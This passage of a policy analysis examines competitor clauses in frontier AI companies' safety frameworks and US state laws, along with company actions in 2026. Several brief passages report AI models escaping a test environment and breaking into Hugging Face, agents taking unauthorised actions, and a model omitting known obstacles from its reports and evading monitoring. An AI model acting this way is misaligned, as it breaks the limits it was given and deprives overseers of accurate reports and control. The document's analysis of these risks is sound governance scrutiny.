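- it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model it rated above medium risk. Under the new policy, it would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

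The fourth condition is more effective than it looks. Two companies with this clause can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each has to stay more protective than the other. A third company with no safeguards could still lead both to reduce theirs to just above its own level, though the second condition might stop them earlier. The clause sets no end date for a reduction, so OpenAI would not have to restore its safeguards if the rival improved.

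OpenAI's framework also allows the same result in a less visible way. In its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same threshold and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The four conditions don't apply to this step. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards partly because its rivals' are weak, without using the clause or announcing anything.

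OpenAI has also written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the minimum requirements of laws in California and the European Union. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe, and its passage on which risks are acceptable doesn't mention competitors. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, so the competitor clause in that framework presumably loosens only those practices.

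### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention rivals' models. In the second, from February 2025, the company wrote that its commitment to the entire policy might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Google DeepMind dropped the sentence from the third version of its framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that September. The remaining clause mainly concerns protecting model weights from theft. It lets Google DeepMind reduce this protection for a model without "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". This is the most defensible of the clauses, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally good one is free to download. However, "publicly available" could also cover a model that people can use but not download,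 and stealing a comparable model would then still matter. Google DeepMind updated the announcement in April 2026, so the framework's wording may have changed too.

Meta's framework of February 2025 builds the comparison with other models into the risk threshold. A model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which Meta defines as one that "would not occur without this particular model". If Meta and another company released equally dangerous models in the same week, either model could enable the catastrophe without the other, so on a literal reading neither would be critical. Meta would need no exemption and have nothing to announce, because its rule would never have applied. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

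Under its framework, also from February 2025, Microsoft assesses the "marginal capability uplift" a model gives beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models. Under Amazon's, from the same month, the company assesses whether a model gives attackers significantly more help than published research and "existing tools, such as internet search". Amazon doesn't say whether existing tools include other companies' models. If they do, its baseline, like Microsoft's, changes as other companies release new models.

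The GovAI brief quotes all three companies' wording as of October 2025. In the quoted passages, only OpenAI promises to announce when it is lowering its safeguards. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, in a clause it has since rewritten.

### What a company has to know about its rival

A company that wants to lower its safeguards because a rival's are weaker has to judge whether the rival's model has crossed the dangerous threshold, whether that model lacks equivalent safeguards, and whether lowering the company's own safeguards would meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all three judgements are hard, and that companies have not explained how they would make them.

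Companies struggle with the first judgement even for their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not yet tell whether the model needed them. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It did not decide that Astra had crossed the threshold until 1 September, after more automated tests and after experts had used the model to break into a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI had complete access to Astra, whereas a company assessing a rival's unreleased model would have little more than press releases and rumours. The clause can apply even when the rival has only developed the model.

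A company can also underestimate a rival's safeguards, because much of the protection is invisible from outside. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring runs during training and testing, so customers don't see it.

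Published test results are of limited help in comparing companies' safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI assembled the test itself, so a competitor whose model refused 85 per cent of the requests in its own test couldn't tell whether its safeguards were weaker than OpenAI's or its test was harder.

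A company under commercial pressure has reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate a rival's, so it is more likely to misjudge them. Outside assessors who work inside several companies could correct for this bias. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a rival gave the same organisations access, they could publish a comparison of the two companies' safeguards, provided both companies allowed it.

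### When a second unguarded model adds risk

Even a company with perfect information about its rival has to show that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues name three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of deliberate misuse to stay the same: attackers must know about the rival's unguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

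Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. The company's model refuses them all, but a rival's equally capable model helps anyone who asks. Only 70 of them know about the rival's model and can use it, so 70 get help. The other 30 either know only the company's more famous model or lack the hardware to run the rival's. If the company drops its safeguards, all 100 get help, an increase of 43 per cent, even though the company could truthfully say that most of the harm would have happened anyway.

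The 70 may also become more dangerous with two unguarded models instead of one, because one model may be good at steps the other fails at. The brief cites a 2024 paper by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt on how attackers can misuse combinations of individually safe models.

Accidents are simpler because they rise with the number of users. Suppose an unguarded model gives dangerous health advice in one conversation in 100,000. If a company handles 10 million conversations a day, dropping its safeguards produces about 100 more cases a day, whatever its rivals do, because bad advice from other chatbots does not protect this company's users.

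The futility argument is weakest for loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes. If one unguarded model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2 per cent. The brief adds that escaped models might make each other worse, for example by exchanging code.

OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between risks from a misaligned model and risks from malicious users. It lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area", and in cybersecurity those include safeguards against both. A rival's carelessness doesn't justify loosening safeguards against misalignment. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but only if OpenAI assesses the two kinds of safeguards separately.

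### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways the clauses could weaken standards even if every company assessed its rivals correctly. In one, standards fall suddenly because a single company abandons its safeguards and several others use their clauses at once. This is the race to the bottom that critics of such exemptions fear.

The other is a slow rise in risk through changes that each seem too small to matter. Suppose six companies each lower their safeguards once a year, and each change raises total risk by 3 per cent, too little for any company to consider meaningful. Total risk would be 19 per cent higher after one year and 70 per cent higher after three. No company would have broken its policy, because each compares the new risk with a level that the others have already raised. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that using marginal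 risk this way could cause "risk creep".

A fixed baseline would prevent the slow rise. If each company had to compare total risk with its level in 2025, for example, three or four small increases would together show up as a large one. A fixed baseline would not prevent the sudden fall, because a company could still argue that a rival had already done the damage.

The brief also warns that a company that installs a safeguard and later removes it would struggle to convince a court that the danger was unforeseeable. Nor may it escape liability by arguing that its rivals would have caused the harm anyway. The brief gives the example of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where the dust from any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its dust, yet some courts would hold all five liable. Meta's threshold has the same weakness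 as the mine owners' defence, because it treats a harm that several companies could each have caused as one that none of them caused.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, accusing it of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro. The suit followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without permission, and does not concern the competitor clause. But a public notice that OpenAI had lowered a safeguard because a rival lacked it would be useful evidence for a similar claim. OpenAI therefore has a reason to avoid the clause, but also a reason to weaken safeguards in a way that requires no notice.

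### The case for the clauses

The companies' best argument is that safeguards have drawbacks for the public too. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including finding and repairing security flaws. If attackers can download an equally capable model that refuses nothing, the safeguards mostly hold back defenders. The new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and OpenAI could use that power for something more useful. Customers who leave a heavily guarded model for an unguarded one are also exposed to the unguarded model's accidents.

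A published clause may also be more honest than a promise never to weaken a safeguard, since a company that has made that promise may quietly reinterpret it if it starts losing to a careless rival. Under its clause, OpenAI is supposed to explain its decision if it weakens a safeguard.

The clauses do not depend on lost sales. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about competitive disadvantage, but found that no framework gives it as a reason. The companies that explain their clauses, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue instead that unilateral restraint would be futile.

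I find the argument convincing for misuse when an equally capable open-weight model is already in wide use. Anyone can download and test such a model, so a company doesn't have to guess at its capabilities or safeguards, and its developer can't recall it. That would justify a much narrower exemption than OpenAI's. The EU's code of practice allows roughly this comparison for protection against theft, though its position on other safeguards is less clear.

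The GovAI brief says it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The comparison is fair for accidents, since one airline's crashes don't harm another's passengers. It is less fair for misuse, which is more like a shop checking customers' identity before selling a dangerous chemical when the shop next door sells it to anyone. The checks still stop buyers who don't know about the other shop, but they stop fewer people than if both shops checked.

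Aviation regulators also certify aircraft against detailed standards built on decades of crashes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured evidence of safety before large training runs, but acknowledged that it would be hard to make this as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complications. Without an absolute standard, AI companies compare their safety practices with those of their competitors.

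AI companies could choose a better comparison. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. This test also measures marginal risk, but every improvement by one company raises the standard for the next. OpenAI's clause instead uses the rival with weaker safeguards as the reference point.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

There is little sign that companies have used these clauses. The GovAI brief cites no case up to October 2025, and OpenAI's main statements about Astra don't mention its clause. The other companies haven't promised to announce it if they use theirs, so their silence is weak evidence that they haven't.

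The hardest year for OpenAI's framework was 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Doubts then arose about Astra, which had not been involved. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

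On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold and resumed ten days later. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

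OpenAI slowed down without any assurance that Anthropic, its closest rival, would too. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to stop work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

When OpenAI cleared Astra for release on 1 September, it said the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the framework's ordinary test. It did not say in that statement whether the Safety Advisory Group had counted rivals' models as part of the baseline.

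But OpenAI didn't follow its framework exactly. In April 2025 it had promised to halt development at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards for that level. It had expected to update the framework before any model got there, but Astra reached the threshold first. OpenAI worked out new security requirements over the following weeks while smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. That may have been a reasonable response, and it roughly served the promise's purpose. It also shows that a company that writes and interprets its own rule has some flexibility even without a competitor clause.

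In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this as holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its standards. Shelving a finished model is expensive, and it is stronger evidence of restraint than a two-week pause in training.

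The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model performed about as well as the original Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI also found that it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, better at evading monitoring. OpenAI still rated the model against the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. The company had said in August that it would develop the framework further, but had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

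The events of 2026 are only modest evidence that the clause is harmless. OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful that year, whatever its rivals did. It had just suffered an embarrassing breach and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Several of its senior safety staff had left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause. OpenAI was also one of the two leading developers, and a company that had fallen behind would have more reason to use the clause.

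OpenAI has nevertheless begun to complain of competitive disadvantage. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for common safety standards across the industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the disadvantage of pausing training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models in September. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company gave the pause as an example of the safety decisions it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If it doesn't know this, it can't "rigorously confirm" that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, so it can't meet the first condition of its own clause.

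## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first AI company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. That version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, it could lower a safeguard if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Since February 2026, it has promised the strictest safeguards only if its rivals have them too or are well behind. Yet Anthropic slowed its work several times in the autumn of 2026, and none of those steps depended on its rivals.

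### An emergency exit becomes a footnote

The original policy committed Anthropic to meeting the next of several AI Safety Levels, each a stricter set of safeguards, if a model passed a capability threshold. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed level 3, which includes filters for dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

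Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), if the company fell short of the policy's requirements and stopgap measures failed, it would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

The 2023 exception was narrow. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, quotes the policy's example of a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would also have had to consult governments. An ordinary careless rival would not have met this test, so the exception was closer to a national emergency clause than to a competitive-disadvantage exemption.

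The 2024 version put a much wider exception in a footnote to a sentence about how the company amends its policy. It applied if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because it reasoned that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

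This clause was looser than the one OpenAI adopted in April 2025, because it set no minimum level of safeguards. It also let Anthropic act on a forecast of what a rival was about to do.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both published competitor clauses within six months of Anthropic's footnote. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may have copied the exemption too, though the dates don't prove it.

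### Two columns

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. For each kind of danger, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to take the industry-wide measures if its rivals do not.

The gap between what Anthropic will do alone and what it recommends for the industry is widest for the most dangerous models. If a model could significantly help a team of experts create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic alone will apply its level 3 protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model. That would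 probably take roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research institute RAND that is meant to stop hackers working for governments. In 2025 Anthropic had expected to need its own level 4 safeguards for a similar capability, although it had not yet defined them.

The company did not lower any existing safeguard. It promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and regular reports on the risks of its models.

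### The three scenarios of Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy sets out three scenarios in which Anthropic will go beyond its own column. Anthropic calls these "competitor-contingent commitments."

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
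| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay its own highly capable models until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

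Version 3.0 counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace. The two promises to delay therefore don't cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but couldn't speed up AI progress that much.

The table has no row for the case where a competitor with lax safety practices is close behind, although Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. In that case, the company is committed only to the measures it plans to take on its own.

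A delay uses up Anthropic's lead, so if it is four months ahead and pauses, its promise to delay lapses after about four months at most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With gaps that short, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up.

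One careless company can release Anthropic from its promise to match competitors' strong safety measures, just as Japan could have blocked the treaty on phosphorus matches under the 1905 draft. If five competitors are near the frontier and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being able to make the required argument, all five will be able to make it only about a third of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and it concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

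General upleveling works the other way. A single careful competitor is enough to trigger it, so it raises the standard when someone improves, like the European transport rule on new systems. But it is the weakest of the three promises, because Anthropic can keep developing and releasing models while it catches up.

### Which way doubt cuts

Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and might lower them if its rivals' were weak. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund point out that this changes the baseline, even though Anthropic's promises were always conditional in principle.

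Suppose Anthropic reaches a dangerous threshold in ten possible futures, with competitors close behind in all of them. In three, it can show that a competitor's safeguards are weak. In two, it can show that every competitor's safeguards are strong. In the other five, it can't tell. The strict safeguards would apply in at least seven of these futures under the 2024 policy, but in only two under version 3.0. The difference comes from the five unclear cases, which are likely to be common while companies keep most of their safeguards private.

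If every frontier developer promised to match its competitors' strong safeguards, all of them could keep the promise indefinitely without any having strong safeguards. Each would be waiting for evidence that the others had acted, as France waited for Britain and Germany to ratify the eight-hour convention. Anthropic hopes to avoid this by setting an example, and writes that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but the appendix doesn't oblige it to go first.

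### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic mainly argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

This goes further than the argument that restraint is futile. It implies that restraint does harm, because the careful company loses influence. The argument works only if the company that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on that belief, none will pause.

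How much influence a company loses by falling behind is also uncertain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies make others copy them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still have this effect, though less powerfully. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this concession as a reason not to race for first place.

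Anthropic (2026) also argued from its experience with the policy. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. This uncertainty weakened the company's case for collective action, and the American government had meanwhile turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

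Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a blog post. Williams and Freund summarise a further argument, that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This could mislead the public about the risk.

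On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its policy's thresholds, the ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had contained the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, doubling the pace of AI progress.

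A critic could say that Anthropic moved the threshold just as its models approached it, but the company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material. Its caution over Claude Opus 4 in 2025 also suggests that it did not always act on the incentive to deny that a model had reached a threshold. That incentive probably has the most influence when safeguards are very expensive, as they would be at the higher levels.

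The rewrite weakened the incentive without removing it. Anthropic must delay if it finds that it has both a highly capable model and a clear lead, so it now has a reason to doubt either finding.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Karnofsky himself called this the biggest change in version 3.0. Breaking a promise to pause attracts scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while keeping it sends a credible signal that the danger is serious. Williams and Freund expect much less reaction when a company reports that risk is unacceptably high and releases the model anyway. They were less worried than some other critics, however, because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

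The rewrite also damaged trust in Anthropic. Many people had read the promise as binding despite the footnote, and the company had not corrected them, so they may now doubt its new promises too. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

Comparing three options changed their minds. Anthropic could keep its promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the footnote when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

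However, version 3.0 still gives Anthropic a reason to understate its contribution to the risk, because the company can justify going ahead on the ground that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's. The procedure has improved, though. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps to oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. If Anthropic also judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, the report must explain how the company's safeguards compare with its competitors' and what the company has done to encourage regulation. OpenAI can count its rivals' models as part of the baseline without announcing anything, so Anthropic's procedure is stricter on this point.

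The risk reports are the main replacement for the dropped promise. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering its public models and some it uses only internally, and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that did this in a structured way. But Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a safety researcher would need.

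Amodei acknowledged the problem in a September 2026 essay, writing of such reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Thezvi has often found the reports alarming and informative, but doubts that anyone could write a legal requirement for them that an unwilling company couldn't game.

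Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They argued that if collective action is the problem, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same three scenarios as version 3.0.

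The April changes answered some of the criticism. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. The company described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. But one of the July changes loosened a disclosure requirement, so the company now has to show fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff.

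Anthropic has also kept redefining the threshold for a highly capable model, which determines when its promises to delay apply. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled, with two years' progress happening in one, probably because AI is doing much of the research. If more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would produce an 81-fold gain. The company would not count AI tools keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

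In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. This resembles Anthropic's threshold but doesn't settle whether the company has crossed it. METR measured a narrower range of abilities, and Anthropic's test uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold, and if it decided it had, the promises to delay would become relevant.

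### Slowing down alone

The public argument for version 3.0 suggests that Anthropic would slow down only if others did too. In June 2026 the company still took roughly that position on a full pause, which it supported only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped "under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, recalls dismissing this as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

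But Anthropic had already been holding back a model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held back Mythos for four months. According to Tech Trenches, the delay ran from February to June, and Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead because of it. Appendix A calls for this kind of delay from a company in the lead.

By 1 September Anthropic had also paused some training after Claude models took unauthorised actions, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed a similar pause. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune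 (2026) that this was a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He called the delay of at least six weeks substantial and said it would last longer if safety and security had not improved enough by January. No incident had prompted it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others,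 and was continuing small-scale research during the delay.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, as a risk to investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The newsletter concedes that this is a reason to believe the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic still released new models in September and on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, so investors apparently didn't see a six-week delay as a serious loss, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

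Anthropic is also trying out a voluntary 14-day waiting period. During the 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. Amodei wants people to have time to study a new model before it is used to help build its successor, and he recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The voluntary wait is a small burden because researchers can keep using the previous model and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

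The embedded evaluators are the easiest of these steps for outsiders to judge. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, whatever other companies did. METR's staff began work in the autumn and estimated that AI had helped to double the pace of progress, a finding that a company about to sell shares was unlikely to have chosen to publicise. Thezvi complains that the evaluators get less access than employees because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. But OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November, which is the best evidence so far that a unilateral step can lead a rival to raise its standards.

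These steps weaken the argument Anthropic made in February, at least for delays of weeks or a few months. The company slowed down alone more than once and remained one of the leading developers. It has not tested the harder case, a long delay while a careless rival overtakes it. Such a delay would also be more expensive now that Anthropic has public shareholders. The company warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

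Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic can also end each of these measures when it likes. The November delay lasts until the company is satisfied. A delay under Appendix A would have to last until the company could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead.

Embedded evaluators could make Appendix A more useful. METR is also one of the organisations that OpenAI has agreed to let in, so it might be able to compare the two companies' safeguards. But the promise to match competitors' strong safety measures requires evidence about the safeguards of every competitor with a highly capable model, including any in China.

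## Frontier AI laws and proposals to slow development

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. None of these laws mentions rivals' safeguards. But companies write their own frameworks, so a company with a competitor clause in its framework could lower its safeguards without breaking the law. Several proposals in 2026 would go further and slow AI development. Most depend on rivals agreeing, largely because governments and companies fear that the United States will lose its lead to China if it slows down alone. The available estimates suggest that it could slow down for several months before losing that lead.

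### What California's law enforces

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, such as the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and the safeguards it then needs. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the topics. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the company's annual revenue.

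If a company copied OpenAI's competitor clause into the framework it publishes under SB 53, it could weaken a safeguard and still comply with the framework, and therefore with the law, as long as it first confirmed that a rival lacked the safeguard, announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. Skipping the confirmation would violate both the framework and the law. SB 53 thus lets the state enforce a clause's conditions, which nobody outside the company could otherwise do. This helps only if the conditions are precise. The attorney general would struggle to enforce a threshold like Meta's "uniquely enable" test.

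OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the best-known clauses, have written separate documents for SB 53. OpenAI's doesn't mention competitors in its passage on acceptable risk. The blogger Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will give the state one document and use another "for real". If only the legal document counts as the framework, a company can break its voluntary policy without breaking this part of the law. But SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that quietly dropped a safeguard it still advertised could therefore break the law, whichever document described the safeguard.

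A company can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't limit what counts as a justification, so it would be enough to say that competitors have dropped the same practice.

SB 53 blocks one version of the futility argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A company can point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot, so a competitor's careless release doesn't widen the exclusion. New York and Illinois use the same words. The exclusion covers only information, though, so it doesn't settle whether a company could discount a cyberattack by its own model because a rival's model could have carried out the same attack.

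### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own frameworks allowed it. The technology industry objected, and the law Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December had weaker requirements, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law and has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

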